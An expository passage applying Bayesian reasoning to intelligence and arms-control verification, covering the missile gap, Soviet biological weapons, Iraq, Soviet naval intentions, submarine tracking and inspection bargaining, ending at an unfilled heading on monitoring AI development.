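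Nobody knows these numbers well. An intelligence service cannot easily work out its detection rate, because it has no list of the programmes it missed. The rule is therefore more useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from what an analyst already believes than for producing a precise figure.

### One facility among 10,000 buildings

The search described so far gives one answer for a whole country. Often an observer has to check many places, and then even a very good sensor produces mostly false leads.

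Suppose one of 10,000 buildings contains a secret laboratory. A sensor detects the laboratory 90 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm at 1 per cent of ordinary buildings. It will flag about 100 ordinary buildings and, probably, the laboratory. Each flagged building has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing the laboratory. The flags also do not show that a laboratory exists, because the sensor would flag about 100 buildings even if there were none.

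Cueing helps here, as it did at sea. If the observer checks the flagged buildings with a different sensor of the same quality, only about one false lead should remain, and a building that both sensors flag has about a 45 per cent chance of being the laboratory. But because the laboratory now has to trigger both sensors, the chance of missing it rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

### When a second source helps

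That calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. The table applies the same assumption to the earlier search, with its 70 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Prior | One empty search | Two empty searches | One alarm | Two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 12% | 66% |
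| 20% | 7% | 2% | 78% | 98% |
| 90% | 74% | 47% | 99% | 99.9% |

If the second source merely repeats the first, the probability after two alarms stays at 78 per cent. In many real cases, the second source is partly independent. Suppose that, after a first alarm, a second agency agrees 90 per cent of the time if the programme exists, but also 60 per cent of the time if it does not, because it relies partly on the same informant. Its agreement raises the probability from 78 per cent to only 84 per cent.

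A second empty search adds little evidence if it would miss the same things as the first. Satellites from two different countries will both miss a centrifuge plant inside a mountain, so it means little that the second also finds nothing. A defector who worked in the plant could be wrong about many things, but would know the plant was there despite the mountain hiding it from satellites.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

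In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellites. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, compares the forecasts that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers that analysts later established.

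| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Joint forecast compared with actual | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | About 9 times too high | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 35 to 50 times | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | About 7 to 9 times | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | About 4 to 5 times | 640 |

The analysts had good evidence that the missile existed, because they had followed its test flights. Since the tests continued, they assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was clumsy to use, because its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long and every launch site needed a huge amount of support equipment. So Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a smaller successor.

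There were signs of this. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, used the American missile programme to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would require many factories and as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had found any evidence of them.

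Air Force officers replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. In effect, the two sides agreed that the search had come up empty but disagreed about its detection rate. The limited U-2 coverage partly supported the Air Force, since the spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The Air Force also had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it at first kept largely to itself. When a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites in the spring of 1960, it confirmed only one, the known test range. It rated four others possible and 12 undetermined, and doubted or dismissed the rest.

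In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Early in 1961 tracking of test flights confirmed that a second type of missile was coming, so the Soviet Union was less likely to build many of the first. That spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's missile force barely existed. These sources could fail independently. Cloud might hide a launch site from a satellite but would not mislead Penkovsky, and satellites could photograph the launchers even if Penkovsky was lying.

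In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, in a document reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force disagreed and still estimated about 50. According to a later estimate, also published by the State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed its first long-range missile on only four launchers, all at one complex.

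Partial coverage of potential launch sites can make a large force very improbable, although it cannot strictly disprove one. Bird and Bird write that the agencies were trying to prove a negative, and that only coverage of every potential site would have sufficed. By September 1961 the analysts had good coverage of just over half of the areas where launchers were most likely, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes. If the Soviet Union had had 200 launchers in 25 complexes of eight, and each complex had an even chance of lying in the covered half, the analysts should have found 12 or 13. The chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500.

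The analysts could infer much less about a small force from the same coverage. Fifty launchers would have filled about six complexes, and the analysts could easily have found five or fewer of those. They could rule out 200 launchers fairly safely, but they could not tell 50 from 25, or 25 from four. The Soviet Union might also have chosen places that the satellites covered badly, so the complexes did not necessarily have an even chance of being found. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force generals could go on arguing the worst case until a satellite flight in late 1961 showed that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with missiles.

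Each service also had an interest in the answer. A large Soviet missile force was a reason to give the US Air Force more money, perhaps at the expense of the Army and the Navy. In June 1961 the Army and the Navy estimated "a few" launchers, which was almost exactly right. But Bird and Bird point out that there was little evidence for any estimate, high or low, so the two services' low figure may have reflected their own interests.

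### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Western governments made the opposite mistake about Soviet biological weapons, greatly underestimating the programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. At about the same time, according to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet government decided to set up a large new programme based on genetic engineering. It expanded this work as it signed the 1972 convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the result by far the largest programme of its kind any country has undertaken.

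The programme had five military laboratories and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. These other sites worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat. Satellite pictures of the buildings could not show what was growing in the fermenters. A satellite search therefore had a detection rate hardly higher than its false alarm rate, and years of unremarkable pictures gave very little reassurance.

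The one obvious warning came in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The CIA blamed weapons research. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because anthrax infects livestock. Suppose such an outbreak was five times as likely if the Soviet Union had a secret programme as if it did not. A prior probability of 20 per cent that the programme existed would then rise to 56 per cent, which is enough for serious suspicion but not for certainty. The outbreak also revealed almost nothing about the programme's size.

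That information came from defectors. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. The Spectator (1993) reported that he gave British intelligence disturbing details of the work, and that the Russian president had since admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1992 Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had earlier run one of its largest factories, also defected. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the West learned the full scale of the programme only from such senior defectors. Both men had reasons to make their stories sound important, but they had held different jobs and left three years apart, so their agreement was much stronger evidence than two reports from one man would have been.

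### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, most American analysts thought Iraq was at least several years from a nuclear bomb. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about twice a year. In November 1990 they again found all the declared material in place.

They were right about the declared material, but Iraq was enriching uranium elsewhere. One method used large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter atoms landed in a separate collector. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as wasteful, and few analysts expected anyone to revive it. American planners began the air war with two nuclear targets on their list, but inspectors uncovered more than 20 nuclear sites after the war. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base, and Iraq admitted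 to the programme in July. It had enriched very little uranium by then, but it had come much closer to a bomb than most outsiders had thought.

Outsiders learned almost nothing about undeclared sites from the inspections before the war, because inspectors did not go to them. Suppose the inspections had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a hidden programme if one existed, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if none did. Finding nothing should then have lowered an outsider's estimate that there was a hidden programme only from 20 per cent to about 19.

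After 1991, analysts had good reason to raise their prior and to distrust empty searches in Iraq, but by 2002 they had gone too far. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that the mistaken American estimate of that year rested partly on Iraq's record of concealment and deception. That record was real, but it described Iraq in the early 1990s better than Iraq in 2002. Inspectors had been out of the country since 1998, so analysts had little recent evidence to weigh against it.

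Some of the apparent new evidence came from a single person. The belief that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on the claims of an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made them up. American analysts received his claims in about a hundred separate reports, which did not corroborate one another because they all came from him.

Inspectors returned in November 2002, after the American estimate. By March 2003 they had visited several hundred sites and found no active programme. Their searches were much better than those of 1990, since they could now go to undeclared sites at short notice. Even someone who began 90 per cent sure that there was a programme should have become much less sure. By the table's figures, two independent empty searches would have lowered that to 47 per cent. American and British leaders remained convinced, and their forces found no programme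 after the invasion.

### When missing evidence points to concealment

After an empty search, someone will usually argue that the rival has hidden the programme well. This was true of Soviet biological weapons and of Iraq before 1991, but false of Soviet missiles in 1960 and of Iraq in 2003. The argument is the same each time, so whether it is sound depends on the evidence for it.

If a rival hides a programme, as Iraq did before 1991, so well that the detection rate falls from 70 per cent to 10, an empty search lowers the probability that the programme exists only from 20 per cent to 19. Good concealment therefore makes an empty search less reassuring, but the search still lowers the probability slightly as long as an alarm is more likely when there is a programme than when there is none.

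The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that the rival could hide this programme from this search. An analyst who suspects an enrichment plant at Isfahan can point to tunnels there that are big enough to hold one. The Air Force could point to large areas that no U-2 had photographed. That was a fair explanation for unseen launchers, but a much poorer one for the missing workers and factories, which would have left signs that could be found without flying overhead. A small programme is easier to hide than a large one, so each empty search should at least reduce the estimate of the programme's size.

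The argument becomes unfalsifiable when its supporters treat an alarm as proof of a programme and silence as proof that the rival is hiding one. This violates Bayes' rule. If an alarm would make an observer more confident that there is a programme, the absence of an alarm must make the observer less confident. In the first example, 18 per cent of searches raise an alarm, which puts the probability of a programme at 78 per cent, and 82 per cent find nothing, which puts it at 7 per cent. The weighted average of the two probabilities is 20 per cent, the same as the prior.

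Soviet officials may have held a belief of this kind. They seem not to have accepted that the United States had given up its biological weapons. If they thought no rational government would do so, an American announcement, an open laboratory and an absence of secret plants could all have looked like parts of a deception.

Analysts are less likely to fall into this habit if they say beforehand what they expect to see. The September 1961 estimate did this. It said that the Soviet Union might add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but would have to begin a major building programme within the next year, which analysts would probably detect. If a year had passed without such construction, they would have had to lower their forecast. The estimate for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the true number was 91.

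Missing evidence is occasionally a sign of a secret programme. In 1942 Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. This was suspicious because the same people had been publishing freely until then, and would have been much less likely to stop without a secret project. Soviet secrecy about missiles was not a sign of strength, because the Soviet state kept nearly everything secret, whether it was strong or weak. In 1960 it was hiding how few missiles it had. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors was also ambiguous, since he had reason to keep Iran from learning that he no longer had banned weapons.

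### Accurate counts and a wrong purpose

An observer can detect and count a force correctly and still misjudge its purpose, as Western navies did with the growing Soviet fleet. Ward (2024), in *Out of the Blue*, argues that their success in counting ships contributed to the mistake, because satellites, intercepted signals and underwater microphones produced so much information that analysts neglected the harder question of why Soviet leaders wanted the ships.

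The time that Soviet naval vessels spent outside their home waters did rise, from 800 ship-days in 1956 to 57,800 in 1980. Many Western officers, who already expected Soviet attacks on Atlantic convoys, concluded that the Soviet Union also meant to intervene around the world. Ward calls the underlying error "mirroring", the assumption that a rival will use a capability as one's own side would.

Aircraft-carrying ships are his clearest example. Two Western writers expected in the early 1970s that the submarine-hunting *Moskva* and its sister ship would carry a battalion of marines for landings abroad. The later Kiev class carried about a dozen short-range jets, mainly to defend the ships themselves. When two of these ships sailed to the Pacific, Western observers thought the Soviets were preparing for intervention, because American carriers were used that way.

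The Soviet war plan was mostly defensive. The navy was to guard its own missile submarines and keep Western carriers and submarines away from the Soviet coast. As ships and aircraft improved, the defended zone grew to reach up to 2,500 kilometres into the Norwegian Sea and the north-west Pacific. This brought more Soviet warships close to Britain and Japan, as an aggressive plan would have. Because either plan would have put much the same ships in much the same places, even a perfect count could not show which one the navy was following.

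Other evidence could help tell them apart. Amphibious landings played only a small part in Soviet exercises, and the navy never acquired enough foreign bases to fight for long far from home. Its commander, Admiral Gorshkov, also wrote at length about what he wanted the fleet to do. British naval intelligence dismissed his early articles as "the usual bombast". Some of what he wrote was bombast, but he also played down attacks on merchant shipping, which Western officers were treating as his main purpose.

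Ward's case is stronger for the Soviet war plan than for what the navy did in peacetime. In 1975 and 1976 the Soviet Union helped move 12,000 Cuban troops to Angola by sea and air, and it used its fleet to win influence in Africa and Asia. A government on the other side of such a conflict could reasonably call this expansion. Soviet leaders also had no single, fixed purpose for an observer to discover. The CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War* quotes a 1967 article in which Gorshkov complained that influential people in the mid-1950s had thought atomic weapons made the navy worthless.

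Some realist scholars, including John Mearsheimer, argue that planners should judge a rival by its capabilities, because intentions can change much faster than fleets. This is a good reason to prepare for a hostile use of Soviet ships, but an analyst who treats it as evidence that Soviet leaders were planning one will report a threat with more confidence than the facts support.

It is less clear how much the misreading mattered. Ward thinks that American naval leaders used it to justify expanding the navy in the 1980s, even though the CIA had estimated in 1978 that the Soviet navy would commit no more than a tenth of its resources to attacking shipping. Ford and Rosenberg found that the US Navy had accepted the defensive reading by the early 1980s. Both may be right, since politicians could keep citing the ship counts after naval planners had changed their minds. The planners also had a use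 for a large fleet against a defensive opponent. The American strategy published in 1986 called for sending carriers towards the Soviet coast, into the waters the Soviet navy was trying to protect.

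## What watching costs, and how much certainty is enough

A government that is unsure what a rival has can usually collect more evidence, but each method has drawbacks. A navy that follows ships closely needs many ships of its own and risks collisions. Treaty inspectors cost little and provoke almost no one, but the host has a say in what they may see. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Approach | Money | Continuity | Risk of incident | Exposure of sources | What the watched party learns |
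|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close watch | High for each target, less with cheap ships | Almost unbroken while contact lasts | High | Serious if a secret trail comes to light | On the surface, that someone is following; under water, ideally nothing |
| Distant sensors | High to build, moderate to run | Always on, but contacts come and go | Low | High, because the target can reduce its signature | Little, until the watcher acts on a contact |
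| Satellites | High to own, low to buy pictures from | Periodic | Low | Moderate | When they pass, and roughly what they can see |
| Human sources | Low | Irregular | Moderate | Very high | Nothing, until it catches the source |
| Inspection by consent | Low | Brief visits, or constant watch at a few agreed sites | Low | Low | Almost exactly what the inspectors saw |

### What governments spend

The United States publishes little more than the totals of its intelligence budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies that serve national leaders (ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*). The Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces in the field, received another $30.9 billion (ExecutiveGov's *DOW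 Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*). Together they received $109 billion, about $8 billion more than in 2025. For 2027 the government has asked for about $132 billion, and nearly all of the increase over its 2026 request is for the military programme.

These totals leave out part of the cost of watching. UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion* notes that the military programme excludes some drones and other equipment whose main purpose is not intelligence. Attack submarines are presumably excluded too, so the cost of a trail like that of the *Batfish* would appear mostly in the Navy's ordinary budget. The totals also include much spending unrelated to rival arsenals, such as work on terrorism.

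The CTBTO, which runs the global network for detecting nuclear tests, spends roughly $130 million a year. American intelligence agencies spend that much in about ten and a half hours. But the CTBTO only has to look for nuclear tests, its member states let it put stations on their territory, and it leaves it to governments to accuse a country of testing.

Spies cost even less money, but they can lose their lives. Oleg Penkovsky, who told the West that the missile gap was a hoax, cost almost nothing compared with a satellite. Soviet authorities arrested him in October 1962 and executed him the next year.

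States rarely forgo inspections because of the expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and call the cost of inspectors and their equipment typically negligible by comparison.

### The U-2 and the *Pueblo*

A state may treat being watched as an attack on its sovereignty, even if the watcher does no damage. From July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Soviet radar could track the planes, but the government came to say little about them in public because complaining would have drawn attention to its failure to stop them. President Eisenhower said in 1959 that nothing would make him ask for a declaration of war more quickly than Soviet aircraft flying over the United States.

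On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather plane had strayed off course. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in custody. Eisenhower took responsibility but would not apologise, and a Paris summit on Berlin and a nuclear test ban collapsed two weeks after the shootdown. It might have failed anyway, because the two sides were far apart on Berlin. The loss of photographs is easier to measure. Eisenhower ended the flights over the Soviet Union, and American analysts, who were still arguing about the missile gap, got no new pictures of its interior until the Corona satellite succeeded in August.

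The *Pueblo* was a small cargo ship that the US Navy had converted for eavesdropping, following the example of the Soviet trawlers. On 23 January 1968 it was intercepting North Korean signals off the port of Wonsan when North Korean vessels surrounded and seized it. The United States said the ship was in international waters, while North Korea said it had intruded. One American sailor died, and North Korea held the other 82 men for 11 months. It released them after an American general signed an apology, which he had disowned aloud just before signing.

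American planners had rated the risk of the voyage as minimal. The Soviet navy had left such ships alone, partly because the Americans could just as easily seize Soviet trawlers off the American coast, but North Korea had no trawlers there. The North Koreans also captured cipher machines and secret papers that the crew had failed to destroy. The machines were of limited use without their keys, but John Walker had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union.

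### Concealing or revealing what one can do

If the rival has not noticed the watching, the watcher has to use what it learns without revealing how it learned it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a capability clandestine if it may stop working once the rival knows about it. Unlike a new tank, which still works after the enemy has read about it, the American ability to track Soviet missile submarines could be lost if the Soviet navy learned of it and made its submarines quieter.

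The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union has not yet told anyone about it. A navy that secretly follows enemy submarines has a similar problem, because it cannot use its wartime advantage to discourage the enemy from starting a war. The enemy may not believe the navy if it merely announces the advantage, and may learn what to fix if the navy demonstrates it.

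Green and Long advise governments to ask, before revealing a secret capability, how easily they could replace it and how readily the rival could counter it. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and Moscow gave a false account. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to expose the lie. It had other ways to collect such intercepts, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the expense and trouble of changing their radios and procedures. But the administration apparently told Moscow nothing about CANOPY WING, a programme to disrupt the Soviet command of nuclear forces, which is known only from East German intelligence sources. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed that weakness in its command system quite cheaply. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, uses the same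 two considerations to explain what states reveal in a long peacetime rivalry, when impressing an opponent may be worth some loss of advantage in war.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, replies that a navy can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. It can show that it can hit ships at a certain range, for example, while hiding how its missiles find them. Green and Long give a similar example from the 1980s, when American intelligence reportedly fed the Soviet Union false technical details about stealth aircraft. Moscow learned that the aircraft were a real threat, but in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had found a way to detect them. Holmes also points out that secrecy can weaken a force in war, because crews get little realistic practice with equipment they are not allowed to show. It can also keep information from commanders, as when nobody told Admiral Moorer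 about the POPPY satellites.

A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement has to show evidence to convince other countries, and that evidence may reveal how sharp its satellite pictures are or who its informant is. If it keeps the evidence secret, the rival can continue. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) suggests that commercial satellites can help. A government may find a violation with a secret satellite and then prove it with a picture that anyone can buy.

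### When tracking becomes targeting

An attacker has to know where a weapon is to destroy it. Nuclear states therefore put missiles on submarines and trucks, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that these forces were much less secure during the Cold War than most experts believed, because the United States had become so good at tracking them.

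Their best evidence concerns submarines. American submarines trailed Soviet ones so often that in 1970 alone they collided with them at least three times. When the Soviet navy kept its newer missile submarines close to home, American submarines could still detect some of them as they left port. The United States also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed, which carried details of patrols and repairs. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the Navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and "do a body count", and that American submarines were following those at sea.

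The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack such weapons. The goal, according to a declassified NSA history, was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. A mobile missile travels with a command post, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, and their crews talk to one another by radio. Analysts could learn which roads and launch sites the missiles used by intercepting these conversations over months or years.

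Such knowledge makes an attack far easier. Suppose a launcher moves at 40 kilometres an hour and an American missile arrives half an hour after the last sighting. In open country the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that sighting, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within four kilometres, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area. If the attacker knows that the launcher has to stay on one road, five warheads can cover the 40-kilometre stretch it could be on.

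Nobody outside the government can tell how well this worked. Censors removed two pages on the subject from the NSA history, and a stealthy drone meant to follow the missiles never entered service because the Pentagon cancelled it. Sceptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, when American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green answer that nobody had mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and that the Scud crews used landlines and couriers, so American listeners had little to intercept. Soviet missile crews could have used couriers too, but their leaders would then have had much less control over nuclear weapons in the field.

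Many deterrence theorists doubt that tracking of this kind changes much. They argue that an attacker can never be sure of finding every weapon and that a few surviving weapons could destroy its largest cities, so both sides have good reason to be cautious. The Soviet figures support this argument. The Soviet Union eventually put 36 ten-warhead missiles on trains. An attack that destroyed 75 per cent of them would have left nine missiles with 90 warheads, besides whatever survived elsewhere.

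Long and Green worry that tracking makes a crisis more dangerous, though they do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. A government that fears losing its weapons may scatter them, let junior commanders fire them, or fire first. If it scatters them, the other side's analysts will see this in satellite images and may conclude that an attack is coming. In peacetime the Soviet Union responded more calmly, with quieter submarines and protected patrol areas, but no crisis of the 1980s tested how it would have behaved with its missile submarines in danger. Perse (1986) noted in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* that American officials often said Moscow expected attacks on its missile submarines, and that American statements might have encouraged this expectation.

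The danger is greater for countries with small arsenals, because an attacker has fewer weapons to find. Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and large-scale data analysis could leave even the major nuclear powers unsure that they could retaliate.

### Why states refuse access

Letting inspectors in can expose a state to the same danger, because an enemy could pick targets from the list of bases to be inspected. In a six-step argument, Coe and Vaynman use this risk to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

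1. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could both gain from an agreement that preserved the balance between them at lower cost.
2. Each would be tempted to cheat if it expected to get away with it. The agreement will hold only if there is a high enough chance of detecting a secret build-up.
3. If satellites, spies and other outside means provide that chance, the rivals can do without inspections.
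4. If they do not, the watched state can raise the chance by granting access. With enough access, detection could become certain.
5. Access also reveals other things, such as the state of its defences, that would help the watching state in a war or an arms race.
6. If access reveals too much, the watching state will do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. The watched state can foresee this, so it refuses.

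An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to expose cheating and still safe to grant. If no such level exists, both states keep arming, although both would be better off with a deal.

The temptation to cheat can be written as a formula. Let *q* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *d* the chance that the other side detects it in that period if it has not yet succeeded, *k* the programme's cost, *G* the gain from the finished weapon, and *S* the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance. If later gains count as much as present ones, cheating does not pay when

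[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because the weapon is finished and becomes known or because the other side discovers the programme first. The right side is the expected gain, less the cost. Suppose *q* is 0.1, *k* is 1, *G* is 60 and *S* is 10. The detection rate must then be at least 44 per cent. If satellites and spies achieve 30 per cent, the two states need inspections. But if any inspections that raise the rate above 40 per cent would also make an attack worthwhile, the states cannot reach an agreement.

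Britain and the other naval powers limited their battleships in the 1920s without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. They could not agree to limit their air and land forces. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, so outside observation was not enough, and Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how little it had in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". He and his colleagues feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it if it learned this.

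In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted to search the palaces where Saddam Hussein slept and to question the Special Security Office, which protected him and had hidden his weapons programmes. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in the inspection teams. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman conclude that Saddam obstructed these inspections mainly to stay alive. Koblentz found no evidence for the claim, made in many accounts, that he was bluffing Iran.

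Their explanation of the obstruction is convincing, but they also claim that the United States would have avoided the 2003 war if Saddam had been able to open everything safely. That is harder to believe, because American leaders did not change their minds when inspectors found no active programme in the months before the war. An agreement also requires a government that is willing to accept reassuring evidence.

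The trade-off can ease even when the weapons stay the same. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials later realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. The 1987 treaty instead allowed inspections at agreed places and permanent monitoring at one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

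In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals sometimes become more willing to make agreements when a change of leader or social unrest makes the future uncertain.

### Better sensors and the rule against interference

Vaynman shows that whether better sensors make agreements easier depends on where the sensors are. A satellite can photograph a base with or without a treaty, so using its pictures to check a treaty exposes nothing new. But when a state has to admit sensors to its territory, it wants to know exactly what they record, and the inspecting state may be unwilling to explain how they work. The host can fix a camera's direction and sharpness. It can also decide where a human inspector walks, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check afterwards what he or she remembers. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers, and both governments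 quietly accepted this.

Vaynman expects cheap small satellites to make agreements more likely. She expects artificial intelligence to make them less likely when states use it to analyse what inspections collect, because the inspected state cannot tell what a secret algorithm might extract from apparently harmless data.

In 1972 the superpowers made outside observation more effective without letting inspectors in. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), they promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or deliberately conceal things from them. The Soviet Union had shot down an American plane in 1960 for photographing its territory, but it now agreed to leave alone the American satellites that did much the same job. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites made this agreement possible, since similar talks had failed in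 1964, when the satellites were not yet good enough.

The rule solved only part of the problem. It did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so crews could keep working under their usual covers. It also could not reveal how many warheads were inside a missile or protect the satellites' secrets. In 1978 an American court convicted William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, of selling the Soviet Union a manual for the newest American spy satellite for $3,000. The next year, members of Congress asked whether the United States could still rely on its satellites to verify the second SALT treaty if Moscow knew what they could see.

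Carter's government also had to reveal that the United States photographed the Soviet Union from orbit. No president had publicly acknowledged this until Carter did in October 1978, partly to persuade Americans that their country could check compliance with a new treaty. By Green and Long's reasoning, the secret was worth giving up because the Soviet Union had known of the satellites for years and could do little about them.

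New START, the last treaty to contain the rule, expired in February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes the treaty as the final binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed how many suspicious events each could inspect on site each year. Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that they also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording, but the numbers came to stand for the whole dispute.

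Suppose that 20 suspicious events occur in a year, that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit, and that they always recognise the site of a test when they visit it.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | Chance with 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Even seven inspections are too few if a single secret test would be a disaster, but three might be enough to deter a cautious government if a useful weapon requires a series of tests. A seismologist can estimate how many events will look suspicious. How much harm one hidden test would do and how much risk a government should take are political judgements, so neither number followed from the science.

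Politics also made the numbers hard to change. After conversations between the two countries' negotiators, Khrushchev believed that the Americans would settle for three inspections, and he felt cheated when they did not. President Kennedy needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought seven was too few. The treaty both countries signed that August left out underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

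The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, as Daley summarises her work, concludes from the history of such disputes that technical evidence limits the positions a government can reasonably take but does not determine which one it takes. Instruments have known detection limits, and evasion has drawbacks. Within those limits, political leaders decide how much doubt to accept, and some use real doubts for other ends. Muffling a test in a large cavity, for example, was a real possibility, and both sides of the debate over a ban could cite competent scientists. Opponents stressed the conditions under which muffling would work best and treated any remaining risk as decisive, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

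Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements over verification only because thorough inspections are so dangerous to accept. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, governments could allow as many as the hawks wanted. This argument fits Iraq and the interwar talks well, but fits 1963 less well. Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for spying, but it had already agreed to three a year, and four more visits to earthquake zones would probably not have revealed much more about its defences. The size of the search area and the inspectors' route to it may have mattered more to Soviet security than the number of visits.

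In the 1970s American officials adopted a standard of adequate verification, which was more useful than a demand for certainty because it tied the amount of monitoring to the harm that cheating could do. But someone still had to judge which violations were militarily significant. A few hidden warheads might be tolerable to a government that already had thousands, but could decide a conflict between two countries that had promised to have none.

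Shared technical work can at least narrow the argument. From 1976 a group of scientific experts from both sides of the Cold War spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a test ban. Many of these methods went into the 1996 treaty. The treaty sets no annual quota of inspections, but a state that suspects a test can request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council must approve. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and many opponents said that the United States could not be sure of detecting small tests.

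## Watching AI development: chips, buildings and electricity

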